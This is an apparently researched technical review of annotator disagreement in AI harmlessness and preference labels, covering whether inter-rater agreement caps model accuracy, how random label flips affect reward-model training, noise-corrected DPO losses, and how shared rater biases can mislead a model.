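A rater may call a tie between a response that contains an insult and one that gives risky medical advice, judging them equally harmful even though the harms are very different. *EditReward* (2025), which trains a preference model for image editing, turns ties like this into two comparisons with opposite winners. In a standard Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to counting the tie as half a win for each response, so the model learns that the two are equal overall but not why.

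Raters may also call a tie to avoid a hard decision. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) studied this problem in AI judges that compared pairs of answers, one of which displayed citations. When told more firmly to ignore the citations, the judges stopped preferring worse answers that had them, but they also began to call ties on pairs in which human annotators saw a real difference in quality. The paper calls a tie "calibrated" when people also see no clear winner, and counts it as lost information when people agree that one answer is better.

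Two human annotators checked the pairs. In a set with moderate differences, they agreed on all 100 pairs, and both judged the more complete answer better in 91. In a set with slight differences, they agreed on 96 of 100 pairs, but both judged one answer better in only one of those pairs. Random labelling with the same frequencies would have produced agreement on about 94 pairs in the second set, so kappa would be only about 0.3. The paper instead reports PABAK and AC1, at 0.92 and 0.96, which are high mainly because the annotators rarely saw a difference.

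Giving harm raters a tie option could cause the same problem if they used it for every pair of unsafe responses, including pairs where one is far more dangerous. Researchers can test for this by mixing in pairs with a known difference in severity and counting how many of those pairs raters call ties.

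## Is the agreement rate a ceiling on a model's accuracy?

No, the agreement rate is the lowest value that the accuracy ceiling could have, provided that the raters are interchangeable, judge independently and see nothing that the model can't. If two such raters agree on 63% of comparisons, the best possible model could match one rater's labels on anywhere from 63% to 75.5% of them, depending on how much the comparisons vary in difficulty.

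### A claim without a source

Many researchers believe that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six statements of this belief from papers on language processing. Some were about measurement, such as the claim that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". Another made the stronger claim that average agreement is a bound "on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the six cited evidence, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find a source for the claim that agreement limits performance.

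Five years later, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim still appearing in journal articles, university lectures and slides by well-known textbook authors. Believing it can lead researchers to spend money on unnecessary annotation. The researchers who built SimLex-999, a 2015 dataset of word similarities, argued for new annotations partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older datasets. If agreement isn't a ceiling, those datasets could still have helped to tell better models from worse ones.

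### Why a model can match people better than they match each other

Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and every rater independently gives the wrong one with the same probability e, the flip rate. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − e)² + e²

A model that is always right agrees with a rater whenever the rater is right, which happens with probability 1 − e. Solving the equation for e gives

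accuracy ceiling = 1 − e = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

When the agreement rate A is 0.63, the flip rate is 0.245 and the ceiling is 0.755. Two raters disagree on 37% of comparisons because either can make a mistake, but a model that makes no mistakes disagrees with a rater on only 24.5%. Richie and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies when one person labels the same items twice, so a rater's self-consistency isn't a ceiling either.

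### When some items are harder than others

Real comparisons aren't equally hard. For a given item, let m be the probability that a randomly chosen rater gives the more popular answer. A model can do no better than to give that answer too. Now let d = 2m − 1, which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. For that item,

agreement between two raters = m² + (1 − m)² = (1 + d²) / 2

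best possible accuracy = m = (1 + d) / 2

Across the dataset, agreement depends on the average of d², and the ceiling depends on the average of d. Since d is between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling is at least A. The average of d also can't exceed the square root of the average of d², because a variance can't be negative, and that square root is √(2A − 1). Therefore

A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

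The ceiling is at the top of this range when all items are equally noisy. It is at the bottom when raters are unanimous on some items and split evenly on the rest. If 26% of comparisons are unanimous and 74% are coin flips, agreement is 0.26 + 0.37 = 0.63, and so is the ceiling. The combinations of ties and clear pairs that could produce 63% agreement give these ceilings, if all the pairs that aren't ties are equally noisy:

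| Share of true ties | Agreement on the other pairs | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 75.5% |
| 30% | 69% | 71% |
| 60% | 82.5% | 66% |
| 74% | 100% | 63% |

For the *BeaverTails* data, the ceiling is between 61% and 73% for harmlessness comparisons and between 82% and 90% for harm labels, if the published rates measure agreement between interchangeable raters. The ceiling for comparisons is probably well below 73%, because some comparisons seem much harder than others. For instance, Meta's safety model predicted choices far better when one response was safe and the other unsafe than when both had the same label.

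Harm labels also vary in difficulty. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three ways of training a classifier on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. One model learned from majority votes, another learned from the full distribution of labels, and a third predicted each annotator's label separately. None of them recovered accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. This result is consistent with a low ceiling on those posts, but another method might still do better.

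### How many labels it takes to tell

An agreement rate can't show where in the range the ceiling lies. For comparisons between two options, even three labels per item aren't enough, because the agreement rate A already determines the share of items on which three raters are unanimous. That share is always (3A − 1)/2, however difficulty is distributed, so it is 44.5% when A is 0.63.

Ten labels per comparison would easily distinguish the two extremes. If 74% of comparisons were coin flips and the rest unanimous, all ten raters would agree on about 26% of them. If every comparison were equally noisy, all ten would agree on only 6%, and splits of seven to three or eight to two would be the most common.

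The distinction also determines whether better test labels would help. Suppose researchers score a model against the majority vote of several raters instead of one rater's label. If all comparisons are equally noisy, the ceiling rises from 75.5% to 85% with three raters and 90% with five. If the noise comes entirely from comparisons where raters choose at random, the ceiling stays at 63% however many raters vote, because the majority vote on those comparisons is also random.

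*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both issues. The researchers built an automatic score for travel plans and tested it on pairs of plans that three experts had compared. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time. Assuming that there were three possible answers and that every pair was equally hard to judge, the researchers calculated that each expert is right about 83.9% of the time, and they took this as the human ceiling. If some pairs are harder than others, the ceiling against one expert's answers could be as low as 71.69%. But the test used majority votes, which would be right about 96% of the time under the researchers' assumptions. The score matched 60.29% of those votes, which is below all of these ceilings.

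Qu and colleagues also describe the score as reaching 82.1% of the human ceiling. They corrected the 60.29% for expert mistakes, which gave 68.9%, and divided that by 83.9%. But 68.9% is already an estimate of how often the score is right, so its maximum is 100%, not 83.9%. The 82.1% is the ratio of the score's accuracy to a single expert's.

### Evidence from biomedical language processing

Boguslav and Cohen also looked for systems that had scored higher than the agreement rate. Among about 100 papers, they found six that reported a total of 20 such systems. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting heart attacks from health records, and spotting lies in trial testimony. The systems' median performance was 0.836, compared with a median agreement of 0.75.

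This search shows that such results exist but not how common they are, and some of the comparisons are unfair. Performance was usually measured by F1, which combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Agreement was often measured by kappa, which, unlike F1, subtracts chance agreement. The two measures give nearly equal values when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text. But in the lie-detection task, kappa was only between 0.01 and 0.20, so it was easy for a system to get a higher F1.

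Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results aren't just noise, because performance and agreement were strongly correlated (0.81). Some of that correlation comes from how they chose the systems. If you draw pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep only the pairs where the second number is larger, the two numbers will have a correlation of 0.5.

Richie and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched measures by running simulations. In the simplest one, two artificial annotators labelled items using a single feature, and were more likely to choose "positive" when its value was higher. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model on the combined training labels and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each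 other, with an average F1 of 0.67 versus 0.58 and a kappa of about 0.35 versus 0.16.

These results match the theory. When the two labels are equally common, kappa equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so the highest possible kappa between a model and a rater lies between the raters' own kappa and its square root. If the raters' kappa is 0.16, that range is 0.16 to 0.40, which includes the model's 0.35.

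Richie and colleagues ran a second set of simulations covering 54 combinations of conditions, with 400 runs each. They varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their thresholds for "positive" differed, and whether the model's answers were noisy. They also varied how much the annotators relied on a second feature that was hidden from the model. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the annotators used the hidden feature, and in seven the model's answers were also noisy.

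The model's lead over the agreement rate was largest when the annotators' thresholds differed most. It learned a threshold between theirs, so it agreed with each annotator more often than they agreed with each other. Beating the agreement rate this way doesn't mean the model is right, since neither annotator's threshold was correct.

Lower agreement still tends to go with lower accuracy. In the simplest simulation, the correlation between the two was 0.48 across runs. Richie and colleagues suspect that people believe in the ceiling partly because of this correlation and partly because older models were often too crude to reach the agreement rate.

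Current language models can also agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model and two humans graded another model's answers on a five-level scale. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, kappa was 0.76 between the grading model and the first human, and 0.68 between the two humans. On the full scale, the two humans agreed more than the model and the first human did, possibly because the model used the finer levels differently from people.

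Human agreement is still a common yardstick. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.737 between two annotators, and the best AI judges came close to that when scored against human consensus. The judges may still have had room to improve, because with balanced labels, that level of agreement between people would allow a model to reach a kappa of up to 0.86 with one of them.

### The version for correlations

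For numerical ratings, the ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how measurement error weakens correlations. If only the human ratings contain error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items. A perfect predictor has a correlation of 1 with the items' true scores, so its correlation with the observed ratings is √reliability.

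Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, worked this out for ratings of how safe streets look. People gave 3,669 ratings to 494 street images, an average of 7.4 per image. The researchers repeatedly split each image's raters into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings, which had a correlation of 0.356. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates the reliability of the full set of ratings from that of half of it:

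reliability = 2 × 0.356 / (1 + 0.356) = 0.525

The square root is 0.725, although Parkinson and colleagues report 0.737. Their system's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, or about 36% of the ceiling. A second system, which did 44% better on a standard benchmark, reached only 0.250. Disagreement among raters can't explain why both did so badly, because the ceiling was nearly three times as high.

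Averaging more ratings raises the ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that it would be 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

The square-root rule also applies to comparisons. If raters pick each position equally often, kappa is the reliability of a single choice, so 63% agreement (a kappa of 0.26) allows a correlation of up to 0.51 between a model's scores and one rater's choices. A model can reach that limit however difficulty is distributed, as long as its scores reflect how raters would split on each pair. Accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher, so its ceiling ranges from 63% to 75.5% depending on how difficulty is distributed.

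### Estimating the ceiling from several labels

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any model could achieve, so the accuracy ceiling is one minus the Bayes error. For two categories, let η be the probability that a randomly chosen rater would call an item harmful. The share of raters in the minority on that item is min(η, 1 − η), and the Bayes error is the average of this share over all items.

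Estimating the ceiling from the observed split on each item gives too high a result when items have few labels. If the agreement rate A is 0.63 and each comparison has three labels, 55.5% of comparisons will split two to one. Assigning each of those an error rate of one third gives a Bayes error of 18.5% and a ceiling of 81.5%, which is higher than the true ceiling can be.

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the estimated ceiling is never too low on average, and that the overestimate shrinks much more slowly with added labels on items that split raters evenly. If all comparisons were equally noisy, ten labels per comparison would give an estimated ceiling of about 76%, close to the true 75.5%. If 74% of comparisons were coin flips and raters always agreed on the rest, ten labels would give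 72%, and 50 labels would still give 67%, when the true ceiling is 63%.

The labels used to estimate the ceiling also need to come from the same process as the test labels. Ushio and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. People had in effect labelled the original images at full size, but a later project collected about 50 labels per image from people who saw only shrunken versions. The later labels implied a Bayes error above the error rate of an existing image classifier, which is impossible if the labels fit the task. The same problem could arise if researchers estimated a ceiling from experts' labels and tested a model on crowdworkers' labels. Ushio and colleagues offer a correction that works if the mismatched labels still rank items in the right order and some labels from the original process are available.

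Another approach uses entropy, which measures how evenly the labels on an item are split. With two categories, it runs from 0 bits for a unanimous item to 1 bit for an even split. Fano's inequality converts entropy into a minimum error rate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) applies it one item at a time, and for two categories the minimum error rate is exactly min(η, 1 − η). Applying it to a dataset's average entropy gives a looser bound. If 74% of comparisons are evenly split and the rest are unanimous, average entropy is 0.74 bits, which implies only that accuracy can't exceed 79%.

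Inoshita tested several estimators of unavoidable error on GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels with about three annotators per text. A public classifier sorting the texts into seven categories was wrong 38.8% of the time. Estimates of the share of this error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible model, so Inoshita treats it as a sign that the estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training. The only conclusion that held up across his checks was that at least a third of the error was unavoidable.

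Inoshita also examined a dataset of about 10,750 texts, where five annotators had labelled each text as offensive or not. These labels are closer to harm labels. A classifier was wrong on 33.2% of the texts, and estimates of the share of this error that was unavoidable ranged from 41% to 64%. So even with five labels per text, Inoshita couldn't tell whether most of the error came from the classifier or the labels.

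When harm is rare, the accuracy ceiling can be uninformative. Suppose 10% of responses are disputed, meaning that half of all raters would flag each one, and nobody would flag the rest. Then 5% of labels are "harmful", and a model that passes everything has 95% accuracy, which is the ceiling. A model that flags every disputed response also has 95% accuracy but is far more useful. The balanced error rate, which averages the error rates on harmful and safe labels, is 50% for the model that passes everything and 2.6% for the model that flags disputed responses. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) provides ways to estimate the best possible balanced error rate from the same kind of labels.

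### Certifying that a model beats its labellers

Agreement rates can sometimes show that a model is more accurate than the average annotator, even when nobody knows the right answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, compare two bounds. The average annotator's accuracy can't exceed the square root of the average agreement between annotators, because two annotators who are both right must agree. A model's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, such as a majority vote. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

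With 63% agreement, the annotators' bound is √0.63, or 79.4%, so a model would have to match the combined labels more than 79.4% of the time. No model could do this reliably with one label per comparison, because the ceiling is at most 75.5%. If the comparisons were equally noisy, using the majority label from three raters would raise the ceiling to 85%, and a model could then exceed the bound.

Xu and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The annotators' bound was 87.9%, and the best model matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time. The confidence that the model was better than the average annotator was above 99.9%. For a smaller dataset of film-review sentiment, the bound was 93.9% and the best model matched 97.1% of the labels, but the confidence was only 47% to 62%, depending on how it was calculated.

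The bound on the model's accuracy assumes that, with two categories, the model is right at least half the time when the combined human label is wrong. This assumption may not hold for harm labels. Xu and colleagues confirmed it in two counting tasks with known answers, in which people and models had to name the most common colour or shape in an image. But those models had learned from computer-generated images with known contents, whereas a preference model learns from people's labels, so it may repeat their shared mistakes and get credit for agreeing with them. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumption on a small set of items with trusted answers.

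### When the formulas break

Shared mistakes also change what the accuracy ceiling means. Suppose all raters overlook the same kind of danger in 10% of responses and judge the rest correctly. They always agree, so the ceiling is 100%, but a model can reach it only by making the same mistakes. A model that is always right scores 90%. The formula still gives the highest possible match with the labels, but the best-scoring model is no longer the most accurate.

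Raters can agree with each other more than any model agrees with them if they share information that the model lacks. For example, if two raters see the responses in the same order and tend to pick the first when the responses are tied, they will agree on more than half of ties, but a model that doesn't know the order can match only half of their choices there. An AI's suggestion on the raters' screen, or parts of the conversation that the model doesn't receive, could have the same effect.

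The range also assumes that raters are interchangeable. Anthropic's 63% compares crowdworkers with researchers, so it doesn't determine a ceiling for either group. The crowdworkers might agree with each other 90% of the time but share a view of harm that the researchers reject. A model could then match more than 90% of the crowdworkers' labels. Agreement of 63% between two groups is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 63% to 100% for one group's labels.

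Even within a group, a single ceiling can hide large differences between people. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well* (2026) tested models that predict individual annotators' labels and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with everyone else. This disagreement predicted the errors much better than the number of labels each annotator had provided.

Substituting kappa for A gives the wrong ceiling. The annotators for *EUDAIMONIA* agreed on 88.9% of responses and had a kappa of 0.76. With A = 0.889, the top of the range is 94%, but using 0.76 gives 86%, which is lower than the agreement rate. For kappas below 0.5, which are common for harmlessness comparisons, the formula would require the square root of a negative number. When the two labels are equally common, the correct version is (1 + √kappa)/2. Otherwise, researchers need the observed agreement, which many studies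 leave out when they report kappa.

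## How much does random disagreement limit what a model can learn?

Random mistakes increase the number of labels a model needs, but they don't stop it from learning which of two responses is less harmful. They do obscure how much less harmful it is. If all disagreement came from random mistakes, a model would need almost four times as many labels at 63% agreement as it would with no mistakes.

### Why the ranking survives

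Suppose careful raters would choose response A over response B with probability p, but a slip, such as a misread word or a wrong click, reverses each label with probability e. A then wins in the dataset with probability

observed probability = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

An agreement rate of 63% corresponds to a flip rate e of 0.245, by the formula in the previous section. At that rate, a 90% preference appears in the data as 70%, a 60% preference as 55%, and an even split stays even. As long as e is below 0.5, a higher p always gives a higher observed probability, so flips don't change which response wins more often.

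Most comparisons have only one label, but a model can pool labels from similar pairs. Suppose 25 comparisons each pit a racial insult against a polite refusal. If each label has a 24.5% chance of being wrong, a majority of the 25 labels will favour the refusal 99.7% of the time.

### The cost in data

Fisher information measures how much a label helps in estimating p. It is the square of how fast the observed probability changes with p, divided by the variance of the label. Random flips with probability e multiply that rate by 1 − 2e. For closely matched pairs, the variance is about ¼ with or without flips, so the information in each label is multiplied by about (1 − 2e)².

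If random label flips cause all the disagreement, each label carries 2A − 1 times as much information as an error-free one, where A is the agreement rate. For balanced comparisons, this factor is also kappa. At 63% agreement the factor is 0.26, so a model needs about 3.8 times as many labels as it would without flips. By this estimate, Anthropic's 42,000 harmlessness comparisons contain as much information as about 11,000 error-free ones.

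Estimating a strong preference precisely takes more labels. At the same flip rate, a 90% preference needs about nine times as many, although a few are enough to show which response is better.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove that the same factor applies to a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that corrects for flips. This version needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons to guarantee the same quality, where e is the flip rate. The proof covers a simplified class of models and assumes that the starting model's responses are varied enough to learn from. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 25 at 40% and infinite at 50%.

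### What happens to the strength of a preference

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that people choose the higher-scored one. Even if A is so much safer that every careful rater would choose it, flips keep its observed share of wins at 1 − e. A model that ignores flips can therefore infer a gap of at most

largest gap = ln[(1 − e)/e]

For a flip rate of 0.245, the limit is about 1.1 points:

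| True gap | Observed share of wins | Gap the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.11 |
| 8 | 75% | 1.12 |

A mild insult might deserve to score three points below a harmless refusal, and working instructions for a weapon eight points below it. The model would infer gaps of 1.00 and 1.12 points. This could matter if a developer adds the harmlessness score to a helpfulness score, because a dangerous answer that is two points more helpful than the refusal would then get a higher total.

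The limit applies to pairs that raters compare directly. If the dataset also compares the weapon instructions with the insult, and the insult with something milder, the smaller gaps can add up to more than 1.1. But the model can't fit both these chains of comparisons and the direct comparisons, so the final scores depend partly on which pairs the dataset includes.

A flip rate of 0.245 is also probably too high for the clearest cases. Meta's safety model predicted 94.3% of the choices that annotators had marked "significantly better". No model could do that reliably if random flips affected more than about 5.7% of those labels, and that rate would allow a gap of 2.8. Since much of the disagreement probably comes from close pairs, random flips should limit large gaps less than the overall agreement rate suggests.

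Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response can recover some of the lost information. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The model learns how large a score gap each label represents, so researchers don't have to choose those values by hand. On new data, its predictions were within one level of the annotator's label about 85% of the time.

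### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can test these predictions by flipping some of the labels in a dataset and training on the result. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets. Four reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data kept between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy, and those trained on the Peking University safety data kept between 85% and 94%.

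Shen and colleagues conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. But guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of that would mean falling to 55%, leaving only a quarter of its original lead over guessing.

The accuracy losses on the safety data are close to what the theory predicts. Flipping 30% of labels should reduce the information in each label to 16% of its former value, much like halving the dataset 2.6 times. In the same experiments, doubling the safety data improved accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, depending on the model, so the predicted loss is roughly 6% to 12%. The actual losses were 6% to 15%.

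Shen and colleagues also found that flipping labels pushed the models' predicted probabilities towards 50%. This happened sooner with Anthropic's data than with some of the other datasets. They take this as a sign that Anthropic's labels were noisier to begin with.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons, with up to half the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and its accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% reversed. The average score gap, which measures strength of preference, shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels reversed in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. For small gaps, the formula predicts halving at 25%, which is between the two.

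Wu then used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The benefit over choosing at random declined as the flip rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. Yet every model, even the one trained on pure noise, gave its chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew. A developer who looked only at those scores would see an improvement that wasn't real. The judge in this test was a reward model trained on the original labels, so it shared whatever mistakes they contained.

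Randomly flipped labels can also make a model rely more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. More labels would help the model distinguish such features from harm, provided the flips are unrelated to length.

### Better results from labels with a kappa of 0.55

*Paved with True Intents* tests more directly whether labels with modest agreement can improve a safety classifier. Its annotators relabeled 1,275 borderline prompts with a kappa of 0.55, and their labels differed from the dataset's original ones on about 27% of the prompts. The annotators also wrote a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve.

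The researchers trained a classifier on each set of labels in the same way. A large language model wrote explanations for the labels, and a smaller model learned from those explanations. The smaller model's average F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the new labels, and 0.822 with the new labels and the descriptions of intent.

So the new labels were more useful than the ones they replaced, even with a kappa of 0.55. The first gain is small, though, and the comparison doesn't show how well the classifier would have done with error-free labels. The larger model's prior knowledge may have made up for some mistakes in the labels. Labels for users' prompts are also only indirect evidence about harmlessness data.

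Another experiment from the same study used reinforcement learning to train a model on these prompts, with a reward that depended on both the harm label and the description of intent. The model averaged an F1 of 0.836 on five outside tests. The best existing safety classifier in the comparison scored 0.809, although such classifiers had learned from far more data.

### When harm is rare

Rare harm creates another shortage. Take the raters from the earlier examples, who catch 90% of harmful responses and pass 95% of safe ones, and give them 10,000 responses of which 100 are harmful:

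| | Truly harmful | Safe | Share truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One rater flags | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two raters both flag | 81 | 25 | 77% |

A model trained on one rater's flags would get more than five false examples of harm for every true one. Requiring two flags removes most of the false examples but also loses nine of the true ones. The 77% would be lower if the same safe responses tended to confuse both raters.

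A model could learn to tell harmful types of response from safe ones even with single-rater labels, given enough examples of each type. These raters would flag 90% of responses of a type that is always harmful, and 5% of responses of a type that is always safe. But 10,000 labels include only 100 harmful responses across all kinds of harm, so some kinds may not appear. Reporting AC1 instead of kappa would raise the agreement figure without adding any harmful examples.

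### Training that corrects for flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can correct for it during training. An ordinary preference model minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the response the rater chose. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the label − e × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss that the correct labels would have given. Each flipped label pulls the model harder in the wrong direction than it did without the correction, but the correct labels also pull harder, and there are more of them.

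The researchers tested the method by having a language model write positive endings for film reviews. An automatic sentiment scorer supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for the corrected version, which matched training on clean labels. The test was favourable because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed pairs with similar scores.

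Label smoothing, a common alternative that treats each label as correct with probability 1 − e, scored only 0.83 in the same test. Smoothing keeps a model from becoming overconfident, but it effectively applies the flips a second time, which compresses the score gaps further.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the score gap directly. Writing d for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, their loss is

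corrected loss = −log[(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)], where a is the flip rate divided by one minus the flip rate

Minimising this loss is equivalent to having the model predict the true preference, applying the flip formula to that prediction, and comparing the result with the labels. In a simulation with one pair of responses and a 20% flip rate, an ordinary reward model converged to a preference probability of 80%, while the corrected model approached 100%.

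Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data and used them to choose the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 compared each choice with the starting model's default response. These are the win rates for one of the models they tested, Qwen-3-1.7B:

| Extra labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.4% | 67.6% |
| 20% | 55.5% | 61.8% |
| 40% | 43.9% | 58.2% |

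The correction helped most with the noisiest labels. The gains were smaller for a Llama model on the same data, at 1.4 points with no extra flips and 2.9 points with 40%. None of these tests used harmlessness comparisons.

### What the corrections assume

Developers rarely know the flip rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training. Wang and colleagues prove that training with their loss still gives the right answer if the assumed rate is too high, so developers could choose a high value to be cautious.

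That proof assumes that one response in each pair is always truly better. Suppose instead that careful raters would split 70 to 30 on a pair, with no flips. The true score gap is 0.85. A developer who assumed a flip rate of 0.245 would attribute most of the minority's votes to mistakes and infer a gap of 2.1. With an assumed rate of 0.3 or more, the inferred gap would have no upper limit. The developer can't tell from a single pair's labels whether the 30% made mistakes or judged the responses differently, so the correction can turn a real division of opinion into near-certainty.

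Some methods don't need to know the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies losses for which the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse add up to a constant. If e is the flip rate, random flips then scale the training objective by 1 − 2e and add a constant, which doesn't change the best solution. However, such a loss pushes the gap between the two responses' scores as wide as possible whenever one response wins more than half the time, so the model learns which response is preferred but not how strongly.

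Other methods try to identify the bad labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons whose score gap is sensitive to small changes in the model, because flipped labels are more common among them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) can also reverse suspicious labels. In simulations, one setting corrected between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels, depending on how clear-cut they were. Its estimates were no more accurate than those from a setting that corrected far fewer, so a method can learn well from noisy labels without correcting individual ones.

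Flip rates also differ between people. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate each worker's reliability while learning the scores. They multiply the score gap between two items by a number from −1 to 1, where 1 describes a good rater, 0 someone who chooses at random, and −1 someone who reverses every preference. On 250,249 judgements of which of two faces looked older, this raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%. The gain was much larger when the researchers added simulated spammers, who made up as many as 44% of all workers. The method needs many judgements per worker, which harm datasets often have, and items that recur across comparisons, which they seldom have. The researchers leave its use in training language models to future work.

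These methods all work best when mistakes are unrelated to a response's content, but much of the disagreement about Anthropic's data seems related to it. Yeh, Tao and colleagues compared the labels with the choices of eight highly rated reward models in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024). At least five of the eight disagreed with the label on 39% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 21% of helpfulness comparisons.

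Three annotators then reviewed a sample and explained their choices. Where all eight models and most of the annotators rejected the original label, the original rater had clearly made a mistake in 64% of cases. But where the three annotators disagreed, only 2% of cases were clear mistakes. In most of the others, the annotators used different criteria, set different thresholds for what was acceptable, or faced a question with no objective answer.

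## What does a model learn when disagreement follows a pattern?

The model learns the pattern. If raters' mistakes depend on the kind of response or on who the raters are, more labels of the same kind won't cancel them out. A dataset with high agreement and a shared bias can therefore produce a worse model than one with low agreement and random mistakes.

Suppose two teams label a large set of harmlessness comparisons, each with a right answer. Members of the careless team slip at random on 24.5% of pairs. Members of the careful team slip on only 3%, but they share a blind spot. In a tenth of the pairs, one response confidently recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and they believe that it is the less harmful one. With unlimited labels, a model that learns the more popular answer for each kind of pair would get these results:

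| | Agreement between raters | Kappa | Model's accuracy against the labels | Model's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless team | 63% | 0.26 | 75.5% | 100% |
| Careful team with a blind spot | 94% | 0.88 | 97% | 90% |

The careful team has the higher agreement and the better test score, but its model recommends the dangerous dose.

### Simulated mistakes

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, studied this problem with simulated data, for which they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, and varied how strongly the label depended on the feature. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder's mistakes, producing datasets with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

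When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, even at very low kappas. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Below a certain kappa, its measured accuracy was then higher than its true accuracy, because the test labels had the same bias.

That turning point depended on how closely the labels followed the feature. It was a kappa of about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong, fell within the range researchers commonly tolerate when it was moderate or strong, and could be above 0.8 when it was weak. A kappa of 0.8 therefore doesn't guarantee that a good test score is real. Harm raters who choose "safe" whenever they are in doubt could cause the same problem, since a model would learn to pass doubtful responses and get credit for it on a test set labelled by the same team.

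Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for patterns by taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's label predicts the other's. A relationship suggests that the disagreement isn't random. This check can't work when there are only two labels, because the second coder's label on every disputed item is the opposite of the first's. For safe-or-harmful labels and forced choices, researchers have to look for something else that disputed items share, such as a topic or writing style.

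### Hard items come in clusters

Disagreement can also follow a pattern because some items are harder than others. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. Under this assumption, kappa estimates the share of easy items if both labels are equally common.

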